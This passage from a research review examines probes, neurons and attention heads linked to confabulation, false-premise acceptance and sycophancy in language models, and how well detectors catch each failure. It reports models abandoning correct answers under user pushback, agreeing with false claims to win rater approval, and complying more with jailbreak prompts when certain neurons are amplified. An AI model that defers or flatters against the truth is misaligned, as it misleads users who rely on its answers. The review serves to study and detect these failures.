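Wagner's main dataset is SelfAware, which Yin, Sun and colleagues (2023) introduced in *Do Large Language Models Know What They Don't Know?* It has 2,337 answerable questions and 1,032 that three annotators all judged unanswerable. The unanswerable ones, such as "Are we alone in the universe", are about personal preferences, unsettled science, philosophy or the distant future, or leave out information that a calculation needs. Few of the published examples rest on a false premise.

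Wagner asked each model up to 150 questions of each kind and sorted them into three classes: answerable and answered correctly, answerable and answered wrongly, and unanswerable. The models got only 28% to 42% of the answerable questions right.

Wagner trained four simple classifiers, two to predict whether the model's answer was correct and two to predict whether the question was answerable. In each pair, one classifier used the model's confidence, measured by the probability it gave to the words of its answer and its uncertainty about the first word. The other used the model's activations at the end of the prompt, before it began to answer.

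| Readout (AUROC) | Gemma 2 2B | Qwen2.5 3B | Qwen2.5 7B | Llama 3.1 8B | Qwen2.5 14B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Correctness, from confidence | 0.82 | 0.80 | 0.77 | 0.84 | 0.64 |
| Answerability, from confidence | 0.56 | 0.62 | 0.64 | 0.67 | 0.54 |
| Correctness, from activations | 0.64 | 0.59 | 0.80 | 0.88 | 0.86 |
| Answerability, from activations | 0.98 | 0.97 | 0.98 | 0.99 | 0.99 |

The average scores of the three classes show what each signal separates. These are the averages for Gemma, in standardised units:

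| Class | Confidence | Answerability score |
|---|---|---|
| Answered correctly | 0.77 | 0.90 |
| Answered wrongly | −0.23 | 0.86 |
| Unanswerable | −0.05 | −0.90 |

Right answers, wrong answers and unanswerable questions form an L when plotted by confidence and answerability. Gemma was about as confident on unanswerable questions as on those it got wrong, so no confidence threshold could separate the two. The answerability score was similar for right and wrong answers, so it would miss a wrong answer such as 1962. The other four models showed the same pattern. The confidence gap between wrong answers and unanswerable questions was at most 35% of the gap between right and wrong answers. The answerability gap between right and wrong answers was at most 7% of the gap between wrong answers and unanswerable questions.

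The activations also predicted correctness, and in the three largest models they predicted it better than confidence did, so Wagner calls the pattern a "crossed score geometry" and not a strict double dissociation. The contrast is also weakest in the largest model, where confidence scored 0.64 for predicting correctness and 0.54 for predicting answerability, with overlapping margins of error.

The training labels could have produced part of this pattern, because the answerability classifier learned from examples in which right and wrong answers had the same label. To check, Wagner retrained the classifier without wrong answers. It still placed wrong answers near right ones, and separated them from unanswerable questions with an AUROC of 0.97 to 0.98. This rules out the labels as the explanation, but the wording of the questions could still explain the pattern. Right and wrong answers both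 belong to questions from the same sources, so a classifier that had only learned to recognise those sources would also group them together.

### How much of the signal is wording?

Yin and colleagues took the unanswerable questions from websites such as Quora and the answerable ones from existing question-answering datasets. The two sets therefore differ in style and vocabulary, which explains how a classifier given only the question's words could reach 0.87.

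Kamiński, Galyukshev and colleagues (2026) examined this in six newer models with 8 to 31 billion parameters in *Knowing When Not to Answer*. Their word-based classifier did even better on SelfAware, at 0.94. After they removed everything the words could predict from the activations, probes on the remainder still reached 0.81 to 0.92. So the activations contain more than vocabulary, though they warn that the method reduces the difference in style between the sources without eliminating it.

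Wagner also asked the models whether they could answer each question correctly. Their replies predicted answerability with scores of 0.88 in Gemma and 0.81 in Llama, but only 0.59 to 0.66 in the Qwen models. On a set of questions about real and invented countries, Gemma's ordinary confidence reached 0.90 because it was lower for the invented names. Confidence therefore fails mainly on questions that the model answers with high confidence.

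Another of Wagner's tests kept the wording fixed and changed only the country. Gemma and the smallest Qwen model answered questions about capitals, languages or currencies, including some about countries so obscure that the models probably didn't know the answer. Internal signals identified these questions with scores of 0.80 to 1.00, compared with 0.42 to 0.55 for confidence. This is good evidence that the signals reflect more than wording. But a question about the capital of the Comoros is valid, so the signal here marks missing knowledge, which is a cause of confabulation, rather than a faulty question.

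It is also unclear whether "unanswerable" corresponds to one signal or several. Kamiński and colleagues found that probes trained on SelfAware performed close to chance (0.46 to 0.57) on maths problems with a missing quantity. The gap narrowed in some models when the researchers controlled for wording, so they leave the question open.

### False premises in real questions

*CREPE* (Yu, Min and colleagues, 2022) is a better test of premise acceptance because its sound and faulty questions come from the same source, so their wording reveals much less about which are faulty. The dataset contains about 8,400 questions from a Reddit forum where people ask for simple explanations. Annotators checked whether the most popular reply to each question had identified a false presupposition, and found that this was so for about a quarter of the questions. For example, one user asked "How exactly is current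 stored in power plants?", but power plants do not store current.

Wagner tested 500 questions of each kind and found that every signal was much weaker than on SelfAware:

| Signal | AUROC across the five models |
|---|---|
| Confidence in the answer | 0.50–0.58 |
| Words of the question | 0.59 |
| Asking the model whether it can answer | 0.54–0.66 |
| Asking the model whether the premise is false | 0.43–0.67 |
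| Probe trained on SelfAware | 0.65–0.70 |
| Probe trained on CREPE | 0.69–0.73 |
| Difference between average activations | 0.74–0.78 |

Confidence identified false premises at close to chance, so these models were about as confident answering questions with false premises as sound ones. The internal signals did better, but sometimes only slightly better than asking the model directly about the premise. In Gemma, asking scored 0.66 and the trained probe 0.70. Lavi and colleagues had seen a similar drop. With recalibrated thresholds, their directions had F1 scores of 71 to 79 on SelfAware and 59 to 62 on CREPE.

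Some of the drop may come from debatable labels. Yu and colleagues asked people to identify the faulty questions. Participants scored 85.1 (F1) when they could see the popular reply and 70.9 when they had to research the question themselves. In a sample of the errors made without the reply, 43% were due to real disagreement, for instance over whether the user had assumed the false claim.

Wagner couldn't repeat the three-way comparison on CREPE. Its answers are long explanations that a program can't grade against a key, so there was no class of wrong answers to sound questions. The L-shaped pattern therefore comes from SelfAware, where most unanswerable questions are open or subjective. It shows that confidence and an answerability probe measure different things, but it doesn't directly show that confabulation and acceptance of a false premise have different internal signals.

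### Telling a model to check premises

Wagner next tested whether the probe could help choose which questions should come with the instruction to point out false assumptions. Llama 3.1 8B and Qwen2.5 7B each answered 120 CREPE questions with false premises and 120 with sound ones, all new to the probe. Wagner added the instruction to every question, to a random 35%, or to the 35% that the probe rated most suspect.

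| Questions given the instruction | Llama: false premises disputed | Llama: sound premises disputed | Qwen: false premises disputed | Qwen: sound premises disputed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All | 74% | 57% | 76% | 78% |
| Random 35% | 26% | 20% | 27% | 27% |
| 35% chosen by the probe | 42% | 14% | 41% | 16% |

When every question included the instruction, Qwen was even less selective than Llama, disputing sound premises slightly more often than false ones. In reply to one user, Llama produced the false statement "Neosporin is not an antibiotic". The probe made both models more selective but reduced the share of false premises that Llama caught from 74% to 42%.

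The probe improved the precision of Llama's challenges by less than the rough tripling that Wagner reports. With equal numbers of sound and false premises, the share of challenges that were justified rose from 74/(74 + 57), or 56%, with the blanket instruction to 42/(42 + 14), or 75%, with the probe. The number of justified challenges per unjustified one rose from 1.3 to 3.0, a little more than double. On the forum, only about a quarter of questions have a false premise. If Llama challenged sound and false premises at the same rates there, 30% of its challenges would be justified with the blanket instruction and 50% with the probe.

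A model can be right to challenge a question and still give a wrong correction. Wagner used an automatic check to compare the models' replies with CREPE's reference corrections. With the blanket instruction, the check confirmed a correct challenge to 47% of the false premises for Llama and 61% for Qwen. The check misses some valid paraphrases, but Wagner also found confidently wrong corrections, where the model had replaced premise acceptance with confabulation.

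A probe's benefit also depends on which questions it was trained on. Wagner trained and tested on questions from the same forum, whereas Kamiński and colleagues tested probes on types of question left out of training. When their models abstained on the questions the probe flagged, they behaved correctly in 52% to 61% of cases, declining unanswerable questions and getting answerable ones right. A one-line instruction to abstain when necessary achieved 58% to 66%. The main problem was the threshold for flagging a question. In the two models they analysed in detail, the probe flagged 94% to 99% of maths questions and none of the questions from SQuAD 2.0.

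### Separate limits for two kinds of error

A developer may want separate limits on how often a system answers unanswerable questions and how often it gives wrong answers to answerable ones. Wagner allowed the system to answer at most 15% of the unanswerable questions and to let through at most 50% of the wrong answers the model would otherwise give. Within those limits, the goal is to keep as many of the model's correct answers as possible. The share of correct answers the system keeps is its coverage.

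Wagner's rule is to answer only if both the answerability score and the confidence clear their thresholds. Wagner chose the thresholds on one set of questions and used another to check that the error rates stayed within budget. Because the second set was small, the check used an upper bound on each error rate rather than the observed rate. In Llama 3.1 8B, the rule let through none of 41 unanswerable questions. If the true rate were *r*, the probability of this would be (1 − *r*)⁴¹, which falls to 5% when *r* is about 0.07. The upper bound is therefore 7%, within the 15% budget. The rule also let through 3 of 18 wrong answers, which gives an upper bound of 38%.

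| Rule, Llama 3.1 8B | Coverage | Correct answers kept |
|---|---|---|
| Confidence threshold only | 0.31 | 5 of 16 |
| Answerability threshold only | 0.44 | 7 of 16 |
| Both thresholds | 0.75 | 12 of 16 |
| Both signals combined into one learned score | 0.81 | 13 of 16 |

All four rules met both budgets in this model. Using both signals kept more than twice as many correct answers as using confidence alone, but the test had only 16 correct answers, so the last two rules differ by a single question. Wagner repeated the whole procedure on 100 random splits of the data. The two-threshold rule passed in 68 of them, with an average coverage of 0.59.

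The two-threshold rule also passed in the 14-billion-parameter Qwen model, with a coverage of 0.47, but failed in the other three. When Wagner tightened the wrong-answer budget to 30%, the rule failed in all five. A model that gets most questions wrong has to withhold many answers to stay within that budget, and with only about 20 wrong answers in each check, it would be hard to show that even a good rule had done so.

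Wagner set only the first kind of budget for the false premises in CREPE. The 7- and 8-billion-parameter models had to decline about three-quarters of the sound questions to answer no more than 15% of the faulty ones. Few users would accept that, so a signal with an AUROC of around 0.7 is too weak to control premise acceptance this way.

### What might change in larger models

Wagner tested no model larger than 14 billion parameters, and the leading models of 2026 may well assess questions better when asked. On CREPE, though, size made little difference within the range tested. Asking directly about the premise scored 0.66 with the smallest model and 0.67 with the largest.

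Villuri, Shaik and Doboli (2026), in *When Do Internal Probes Beat Reading the Answer?*, give a reason to expect probes to matter less as models grow. They asked models whether a conclusion followed from a set of premises. A 0.6-billion-parameter Qwen model said yes all 1,200 times, although half of the conclusions were invalid. A probe separated valid from invalid conclusions with a score of 0.96, but the model's relative preference for "yes" over "no" scored 0.89. The model was too inclined to say yes, and moving one threshold raised its accuracy from 50% to 81%. The probe's advantage over the model's preference was 0.076 in this model and 0.008 in an 8-billion-parameter model.

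A misplaced threshold explains less of the failure on false premises. When asked directly whether a question was sound, Qwen2.5 7B gave an average probability of 0.93 for sound questions and 0.84 for faulty ones. It clearly approved too readily, but recalibration would not fix most of the problem, because its AUROC, which does not depend on any threshold, was 0.64.

None of these experiments tested omission. Wagner asked for answers of a few words and scored SelfAware answers only as right or wrong, so the data included nothing like a note that leaves out an allergy. The answerability probe also reads the activations before the model starts to write. It might detect a faulty request, but a note's completeness depends on what the model then includes.

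## Do the failures share one tendency to comply?

*H-Neurons*, from researchers at Tsinghua University, proposes that confabulation and premise acceptance have a common cause in over-compliance, a tendency to satisfy a request even at the expense of truth, safety or integrity. A model that guesses the year a hospital opened should have admitted ignorance, and a model that reports an examination nobody performed should have objected, but both give the user what was asked for. It treats giving in to a user's objections and helping with harmful requests as forms of the same behaviour.

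The evidence for a shared tendency to comply is stronger than a correlation between failure rates, because the researchers intervened in the models. They found neurons whose activity predicts wrong answers to trivia questions, and when they amplified those neurons, the models complied more in all these ways.

### Finding neurons that predict wrong answers

A neuron here is a single unit in one of the model's feed-forward layers, which process the activations between attention steps. To find the relevant neurons, the researchers sampled ten answers to each trivia question. They kept 1,000 questions that the model always got right and 1,000 that it always got wrong without declining to answer. This selection removes lucky guesses, but it mixes errors that the model repeats every time with ones that vary, and Farquhar and colleagues count only the varying errors as confabulations.

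The researchers then measured how much each neuron contributed while the model was writing the words of its answer:

contribution = size of the neuron's output ÷ size of the whole layer's output

They trained a classifier to use these contributions to recognise the answer words in wrong answers. The counterexamples were the answer words in right answers and all the other words in both kinds of response, so a neuron that was active whenever the model stated a fact would not help the classifier tell them apart. The training also penalised the total size of the classifier's weights, which pushed most of them to exactly zero. The neurons left with positive weights are the H-neurons. The classifiers used between 1 in 100,000 and about 1 in 2,900 of each model's neurons.

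The table gives the classifier's accuracy on new answers, half of which were wrong. The figures in brackets are the accuracy of a classifier that used the same number of randomly chosen neurons.

| Model | Trivia | Web questions | Biomedical questions | Invented entities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 78.4% (61.7%) | 71.5% (56.1%) | 75.5% (59.4%) | 91.1% (80.9%) |
| Mistral Small 24B | 81.0% (61.1%) | 71.3% (56.8%) | 69.5% (52.8%) | 86.6% (57.4%) |
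| Gemma 3 4B | 76.9% (62.0%) | 70.7% (59.7%) | 71.0% (56.0%) | 71.9% (56.9%) |
| Gemma 3 27B | 83.6% (65.2%) | 68.6% (58.5%) | 72.0% (61.8%) | 95.9% (58.2%) |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 70.1% (56.1%) | 63.3% (53.0%) | 66.0% (52.9%) | 43.1% (50.6%) |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 82.7% (68.4%) | 67.2% (58.9%) | 74.3% (66.9%) | 96.7% (69.6%) |

On the three sets of real questions, the H-neurons beat random neurons in every model, by 7 to 20 percentage points. The last column is the most relevant to a common cause because its questions ask about things that do not exist, such as the manufacturer of a made-up medicine. A model that names a manufacturer has accepted a false premise as well as confabulated. The H-neurons, which were chosen for their link to wrong trivia answers, also identified these answers in five of the six models. In Llama 3.1 8B, the exception, they scored 43.1%, worse than both random neurons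 and guessing. In Mistral 7B, random neurons reached 80.9%, so much of the signal there was not specific to the H-neurons.

### Turning the neurons up and down

The researchers next multiplied the H-neurons' activations by a factor between 0 (off) and 3 while the models ran, and measured compliance on four tests:

| Test | What counts as compliance |
|---|---|
| FalseQA | Answering a question with a false premise, such as one about cats' feathers, without correcting it |
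| FaithEval | Choosing the answer that a fabricated passage supports |
| Sycophancy | Abandoning a right answer after "I don't think that's right. Are you sure?" |
| Jailbreak | Giving harmful information in response to a prompt designed to get around safety training |

Compliance generally rose with the factor on all four. The average slope was about 3.03 in the three smaller models and 2.40 in the three larger ones. If those slopes are in percentage points, raising the factor from 0 to 3 increased compliance by roughly 9 points in the smaller models and 7 in the larger ones. The increase was not always steady. For example, as amplification increased, Gemma 3 4B first became more likely to abandon right answers and then less likely.

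The H-neurons also seem to form before post-training. Classifiers trained on the finished models still detected wrong answers in the versions trained only on raw text, and post-training changed the H-neurons' weights less than those of most other neurons. This fits evidence from Yao and colleagues that user claims already influence models trained only on raw text.

These results show that one intervention can affect premise acceptance and several kinds of deference. They are weaker evidence about confabulation, because none of the four tests measures how often the model invents things in reply to sound questions. The link to confabulation comes from how the researchers selected the neurons.

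The tests also include no questions with true premises. If switching the neurons off made a model correct more false premises, it might also have made it dispute more true ones, as Wagner's instruction to look for false assumptions did. Amplifying the neurons could disrupt a model's activations so badly that it stops correcting false premises because it is working less well, and FalseQA would count that as compliance. Amplifying random neurons would help to rule this out, but the researchers appear to have used random neurons only as a baseline for detection.

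Compliance is sometimes the right behavior. FaithEval tests whether a model follows the text it receives, so the benchmark scores as accurate the same behavior that the researchers call compliance. A model that writes a consultation note should follow the transcript even when the contents are surprising. Turning the H-neurons down might therefore make the model less likely to accept the doctor's false premise but also less faithful to the transcript, which could add confabulations.

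### Many neurons carry the same signal

Cavus, Sabu and colleagues (2026), in *Hallucination Neurons and Where to Find Them*, repeated the search in Gemma 3 4B and a medical version of the same model. In Gemma, the classifier still distinguished right from wrong answers, with an AUROC of 0.81 on trivia, 0.97 on biomedical questions and 0.63 on web questions, using only four to nine of the model's 348,160 neurons.

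But a different set of neurons could have worked as well. Of the 22 neurons selected across the three question sets, 19 were strongly correlated with at least one unselected neuron. When several neurons carry nearly the same information, the penalty on the weights tends to keep one and drop the rest, and which one it keeps can depend on small differences in the data. When Cavus and colleagues resampled the training data, the selected sets overlapped only moderately. With a penalty that instead spreads weight across correlated neurons, at most a quarter of the original selection remained among the top-ranked neurons.

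Which neurons were selected also depended on the questions. The trivia and biomedical sets shared four neurons, far more than expected by chance. The trivia and web sets shared one, and the biomedical and web sets shared none. Even so, a classifier trained on trivia detected wrong biomedical answers with an AUROC of 0.87. The different neurons therefore seem to be samples from a larger pattern that the question sets partly share.

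That pattern may not extend far beyond factual questions. Vaddi and Vaddi (2026), in *Do Hallucination Neurons Generalize?*, tested H-neurons in five models across six domains, including law, finance, moral reasoning and flaws in code. Classifiers had an average AUROC of 0.783 within a domain but only 0.563 when applied to another. They conclude that hallucination has no single neural signature. If confabulation has different signatures in law and in code, it seems less likely that confabulation and premise acceptance share a single neural cause.

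Cavus and colleagues also tested whether the neurons affect behaviour, and conclude that they do as a group. The effects were small:

| Accuracy | Neurons off | Unchanged | Neurons doubled | Random neurons |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 4B, trivia | 47.2% | 49.6% | 49.0% | 48.2% |
| Medical version, biomedical | 47.7% | 48.6% | 46.7% | 50.4% |

The drops from switching the neurons off were statistically significant, but the test compared the results with the unchanged model, not with the model after random neurons were switched off. If the last column shows the effect of switching off random neurons, more than half of the 2.4-point drop on trivia would have occurred with random neurons too.

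The name "hallucination neurons" is also awkward because switching these neurons off made the models less accurate. The models may have declined to answer more often, which the scoring treats as a wrong answer. That would fit the over-compliance account. But the models may also have become worse at answering, and Cavus and colleagues did not test for a loss of general ability. They did not test premise acceptance either, so the broader claim about compliance still depends on the original experiments.

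### A common lever is not a common cause

Even if amplifying the H-neurons increases both confabulation and premise acceptance, the two failures could have different causes. Closing a house's main water valve stops both a leaking pipe and an overflowing bath, even though a crack caused the leak and an open tap caused the overflow.

The same could be true of a language model. It might give the wrong opening year because it never learned the right one, and write "chest examined" because it did not check the doctor's assumption. In both cases, it must then either continue with an answer or stop and object. Neurons that influence this step would change both failure rates without causing the missing fact or the unchecked premise. Si and colleagues found a similar effect in models that answer questions about images, where one adjustment to attention changed the rates of missed and invented objects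 in opposite directions.

This would also reconcile *H-Neurons* with Wagner's answerability probes, which distinguished unanswerable questions from answerable ones that the model got wrong. Those probes read the activations before the model began to answer, while the H-neuron classifier reads them during the answer. A model could have separate signals for a missing fact and a faulty question, and a shared tendency to answer could then override both.

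A better test for a common cause would not alter the model. Researchers could check whether the H-neurons are unusually active when a model accepts a premise without inventing anything, as in "chest examined". The questions about invented entities cannot be used for this, because their answers contain both failures.

### Attention heads that register a false claim

In *LLMs Know They're Wrong and Agree Anyway*, Pandey (2026) looked for shared parts among attention heads in twelve open models with 1.5 to 72 billion parameters. One test compared prompts where the user gave a right answer with prompts where the user gave a wrong one. Another compared true and false statements without any user opinion. Pandey ranked the heads in each test by how much their output differed between the two conditions. Each test used different facts.

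The two tests produced similar rankings of attention heads. In Gemma 2 2B, which has 208 heads, 13 of the top 15 in one test were also in the top 15 in the other, compared with about one expected by chance. Across the twelve models, the overlap was 40% to 87%. Some overlap is normal even for unrelated tasks, but comparisons with sentiment and topic tasks produced much less.

Pandey then silenced the shared heads in Gemma 2 2B. The model agreed with false beliefs 81% of the time, up from 28%, while its accuracy at judging statements barely changed, from 69% to 70%. The heads therefore seem to help the model resist a mistaken user, though it can judge statements without them. Accuracy also barely changed in a 32-billion-parameter Qwen model. It stayed at 50% in Qwen3 8B, but guessing would give the same result on a balanced true-or-false test, so that result is uninformative. In the largest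 models, silencing the heads did not reliably increase agreement with false beliefs, probably because other components compensated.

Pandey calls this a "sycophancy-lying circuit", but it is not a compliance circuit in the sense of *H-Neurons*. Amplifying the H-neurons made models go along with users more, whereas these heads made Gemma go along with them less. The two results suggest that how strongly a model registers an error and how strongly it tends to comply both affect whether it accepts a false claim, so either might cause a failure.

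Training can apparently make a model agree with false beliefs less often without removing the error signal. Llama 3.1 70B agreed with them 39% of the time, while Llama 3.3 70B, which has the same base weights but newer post-training, agreed 3.5% of the time. Yet the number of shared attention heads among the top 72 fell only from 57 to 51.

The word "lying" also makes the result sound closer to confabulation than it is. In the main comparison, the model judged statements it was shown. In a further test, seven models stated falsehoods because the prompt told them to. In neither case did a model invent a fact to fill a gap in its knowledge. A model that never learned when a hospital opened may have no error signal to override when it answers 1962.

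Pandey's own results show why shared parts are weak evidence of a shared process. Many of the heads involved in factual errors were also involved when models agreed with users on contested opinions, which have no right answer. But the direction of their output for opinions was nearly perpendicular to the direction for factual errors, so the same heads were carrying different information in the two cases.

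### One formula for two failures

*Epistemic Traps* argues for a common structure mathematically. It imagines a model that can either agree with a mistaken user or correct them, and that learns from whether raters approve. Let *A* be the probability that raters approve of agreement, and *C* the probability that they approve of a correction. The model wrongly assumes that these add up to 1, so that anything that makes agreement look good must make correction look bad. If it agrees a share *q* of the time, its estimate of the approval rate for agreement settles at:

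θ = *qA* + (1 − *q*)(1 − *C*)

The model prefers to agree whenever θ is above 0.5. Suppose raters approve of agreement 60% of the time and of corrections 80% of the time. A model that always corrects users gets θ = 0.2 and keeps correcting them, while one that always agrees gets θ = 0.6 and keeps agreeing, even though corrections would earn more approval. The tipping point is *q* = 0.75. A model without the false assumption would always correct.

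In this theory, agreement is ruled out only if raters approve of corrections more than half the time and of agreement less than half the time, so rewarding honesty more than agreement is not enough. If both rates are below half, the model keeps alternating between correcting and agreeing.

The theory covers hallucination by relabelling agreement as a fluent falsehood and correction as a truthful answer. Every result carries over, and the paper describes this step as a conceptual generalisation, not a new theorem.

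Failures can follow the same equation but have different mechanisms, just as a weight on a spring and a current in a simple electrical circuit can. The theory also gives each failure its own approval rates and its own θ. If a developer reduced approval of agreement from 60% to 40%, always agreeing would no longer be stable, but fluent falsehoods with a 60% approval rate could persist because the equations don't connect the two. Under the theory, the failures could therefore respond to entirely different fixes.

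This account is also general enough to fit almost any failure in which a model pursues a stand-in for the real goal. Omission would fit, for example, if a model chose a tidy note over a complete one. An account that fits all such failures equally well can't show which of them share a cause.

The researchers gave six models, including DeepSeek-V3.2 and GPT-5 nano, questions that contained factual errors. After each reply, they added the simulated approval or disapproval to the prompt. As they varied the two approval rates, the models' behaviour broadly matched the predictions, including the alternation when both rates were low. This supports the theory for agreement with mistaken users, but the researchers did not separately test whether models invented facts in reply to sound questions.

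### Does sycophancy itself hold together?

Vennemeyer and colleagues could steer agreement with false claims separately from praise. If compliance were a single tendency, these two forms of sycophancy should be especially hard to separate, since they are more alike than confabulation and premise acceptance. They also found that in the early layers of a 30-billion-parameter Qwen model, the directions for agreeing with true claims and agreeing with false ones were almost identical, with a cosine similarity of about 0.99. The similarity fell to about 0.07 by layer 25, then partly recovered in later layers. The direction for praise was nearly perpendicular to both throughout.

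This partly supports both sides. The model seems to have a general agreement signal, but it later distinguishes between agreeing with someone who is right and agreeing with someone who is wrong.

The separation was less clear in a test closer to premise acceptance, in which users pressed a false presupposition over several turns. Steering towards agreement with false claims made the model stop challenging the presupposition 0.26 turns earlier on average, while steering along the direction associated with true claims made it stop 0.02 turns earlier. But both kinds of steering increased the number of times the model changed its position by similar amounts, 0.14 and 0.10 respectively.

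*Persona Vectors* (Chen, Arditi and colleagues, 2025) found steering directions automatically and used them to monitor and control traits such as sycophancy. It treated sycophancy as a single trait, but steering it successfully does not show that it is one, because an averaged direction can shift several behaviours at once.

If training a model to be sycophantic also made it confabulate more, the two traits might share a cause, or the model might have learned both from the same data, since examples of agreement with false claims also teach it to state falsehoods. A cleaner experiment would train the model to flatter users while always answering correctly, and then count how often it confabulates when answering questions without false premises.

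Jain, Yost and Abdullah (2026), in *Gotta Catch them all*, divided sycophancy by apparent motive into warmth, flattery to win approval, and avoidance of conflict. They instructed Gemma 2 9B to adopt each as a persona in 948 situations that put social pressure on it. A model judge given only the responses classified 57.8% of them correctly, but probes on the activations separated the personas perfectly from layer 14 onwards.

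The contrast is weaker than it looks. The judge chose among five conditions, so guessing would have given about 20%, and it recognised flattery 72% of the time. The probes could also have been detecting the instructions, which differed between personas. When Jain and colleagues removed the instructions and used situations alone to produce each kind of sycophancy, the probes still reached 96.7%, but they could have been detecting differences in how the situations were worded.

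The paper's interventions suggest that the three kinds of agreement share much of the same mechanism. All three had a common main direction and used largely the same attention heads, although the abstract refers to "distinct attention circuitry". Removing the directions specific to one kind disrupted the output less than 7% as much as removing the whole layer. The experiment shows that the model represents the three situations differently, but not that three separate mechanisms produce the agreement.

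The answer may also differ between models. In *Dissociating the Internal Representations of Sycophancy in LLMs*, Baez, Karny and Pataranutaporn (2026) compared giving in to a user on a fact with giving in on an opinion. They trained a probe on one kind and tested it on both.

| Model | AUROC, same kind | AUROC, other kind | Similarity of steering directions |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.93–0.98 | 0.87–0.91 | 0.84 |
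| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.91–0.92 | 0.61–0.70 | −0.11 |

Steering showed the same pattern. In Gemma, the directions for opinions and for facts worked about equally well on both kinds of giving in. In Llama, the direction for opinions changed the rate of giving in on opinions by 59 points, while the direction for facts changed it by only 19.

Baez and colleagues' result for Gemma comes from comparing two cases of backing down under pressure. Pandey compared agreeing with an opinion and registering a factual error, and found that their directions are nearly perpendicular. These results seem to conflict, but whether two behaviours appear to share a representation depends partly on which aspect of them researchers isolate.

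These studies make a single, uniform tendency to comply unlikely, at least in some models. But they only compare forms of sycophancy, so they don't show that confabulation is separate from premise acceptance. None of the experiments tested that directly. A direct test would derive one direction from answers that invent details when the question is sound, and another from answers that accept a false premise without adding detail, then steer with each and measure both failures.

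### Omission is missing from the evidence

None of these studies measured omission, and a search found no studies that probe a model's activations for omissions in text. The H-neuron method is hard to apply to omissions because it measures activity while the model writes the words of a wrong answer, and when a model leaves an allergy out of a note, there are no such words.

Fox and colleagues describe the same problem for models that check notes. They cite *AbsenceBench*, which recovered much of the lost performance by inserting a marker wherever text was missing. That doesn't help a checker, which would have to find the gap before it could mark it. A probe could avoid the problem by reading the activations where the patient mentions the allergy in the transcript and predicting whether the finished note will include it.

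*COVERAGE-TRACE* (2026) looks for omissions without using activations. It replaces one fact in the source with a plausible alternative and measures how much this changes the probability that a model assigns to the same summary. The change should be larger if the summary includes the fact than if it leaves the fact out. This can help detect an omission, but it doesn't show whether the model missed the fact, ranked it low or withheld it.

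A tendency to comply may not cause omissions. A doctor who asks for a consultation note wants it to mention the patient's allergy, so a more compliant model should be more likely to include it. Compliance would better explain an omission when the missing fact is unwelcome, as when the models studied by Sathyanathan and colleagues left out evidence against a claim that the user wanted to support.

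Researchers could test this by scaling the H-neurons while a model writes fixed-length notes from transcripts whose required facts are known. If compliance mainly causes the model to omit unwelcome facts, amplifying the neurons should make it leave out more of the facts that contradict the doctor's request, but not more of the others.

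## Which checks detect which failure?

A checker can find the invented smoking habit in the telephone note by looking for it in the transcript. It has to check the note against what was said in the transcript to find the missing allergy, and compare the doctor's request with the transcript to recognise that the request assumes something false. Most detectors make only one of these comparisons, and which one they make largely determines what they miss.

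### Looking for disagreement between samples

Some detectors need no source at all. Semantic entropy, which Farquhar and colleagues published in 2024, groups sampled answers by meaning. If a share *p*ᵢ of the answers falls into group *i*, the score in its simplest version is:

*H* = −Σ *p*ᵢ ln *p*ᵢ

Suppose a model gives a hospital's opening year as 1962 five times, 1948 three times and 1971 twice. The score is 1.03, which suggests that the model is guessing. If it answers 1962 all ten times, the score is 0, the same as for a model that gives the right year, 1926, every time.

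Accepted premises may often be repeated errors of this kind. If the model writes "chest examined" in every draft, the drafts agree. Wagner also found that a model's confidence in a single answer barely separates false premises from sound ones. Omissions pose the same problem, because ten drafts that all lack the allergy also agree. *COVERAGE-TRACE* adapted four detectors based on consistency or uncertainty to look for omissions in meeting summaries. The detectors, which did not include semantic entropy, had AUROCs of only 0.52 to 0.59.

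### Checking each claim

Claim-by-claim verification splits a text into short statements, such as "the patient smokes", and checks each one against a source. The share that passes is called claim precision. Unlike semantic entropy, this method can catch a made-up claim that the model repeats every time.

It can also catch "chest examined", but only if the checker accepts nothing except the transcript as evidence. If the checker also counts the doctor's request as a source, it will treat the false premise as evidence for itself. Models can also misreport their sources. In *Models Verify Sufficiency, Not Validity*, Madiraju (2026) found that models sometimes attributed a premise from the question to the passage they were given, with phrases such as "The passage states". A checker that relied on this attribution would pass the claim.

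Claim verification can't detect omissions because it checks only what the model wrote. A clinical note that leaves out a patient's allergy can still have a claim precision of 1.0.

### Checking the premise

The premise judge in *Authority Bias in Language Models* checks whether a reply challenges a false presupposition that the researchers have already identified. This works for a benchmark, but in ordinary use the judge would first have to find the assumption and confirm that it is false, which takes most of the effort. Wagner's small models did this poorly when asked directly about real questions.

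A check that takes less work is to see whether the model's answer challenges the premise. Madiraju's experiment shows why an answer that doesn't is weak evidence that the premise is sound. The experiment added a made-up premise to school maths problems. Some premises were useless for the calculation ("Given that Jones was born in Ohio, what is the total in dollars?"), while others supplied a missing number ("Given that Jones sells each of them for $3...").

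| Model | Objected, useless premise | Objected, usable premise | Answered, useless premise | Answered, usable premise |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemma 4 E2B | 85.3% | 55.3% | 36.7% | 54.7% |
| Qwen2.5 3B | 67.3% | 47.3% | 46.7% | 75.3% |
| Qwen2.5 7B | 88.7% | 74.0% | 18.7% | 40.0% |
| Gemma 4 26B | 90.7% | 78.7% | 23.3% | 48.7% |

("Objected" means that the reply said the question could not be answered from the information given. A reply could object and still answer, so the columns overlap. Each figure covers 150 problems.)

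When the user's premise gave no usable price, one model replied that the problem contained no financial information. When the premise filled in the missing price with an unsupported $3, the same model multiplied it by 14 and answered $42 without objecting. Tests that only delete a fact and count refusals would therefore overestimate how often models catch false premises.

Madiraju cautions that this isn't clearly a mistake. Nobody told the models to rely only on the problem, and a user who supplies a price may well want the model to use it. The premises were also unsupported rather than demonstrably false. By contrast, a doctor who assumes that an examination took place during a telephone call has made an error that the model could detect from the transcript.

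A detector can also distort a comparison, even when it only checks whether the model answered. Madiraju used text patterns to identify answers, and the first set missed 21.3% of cases with usable premises but only 4.0% of those with useless ones. The table uses the corrected patterns, but the audit that found the problem covered only 40 replies.

### Why gaps are harder to find than additions

*AbsenceBench* (June 2025) gave each model an original document and a copy with about 10% of the lines removed, and asked it to list the missing lines. The documents were poems, number sequences and code changes. A short program could solve the task perfectly, but the best of 14 models, Gemini 2.5 Flash with reasoning, had an average F1 of 71.2%. It scored 95.4% on numbers, 87.3% on poems and 30.9% on code changes.

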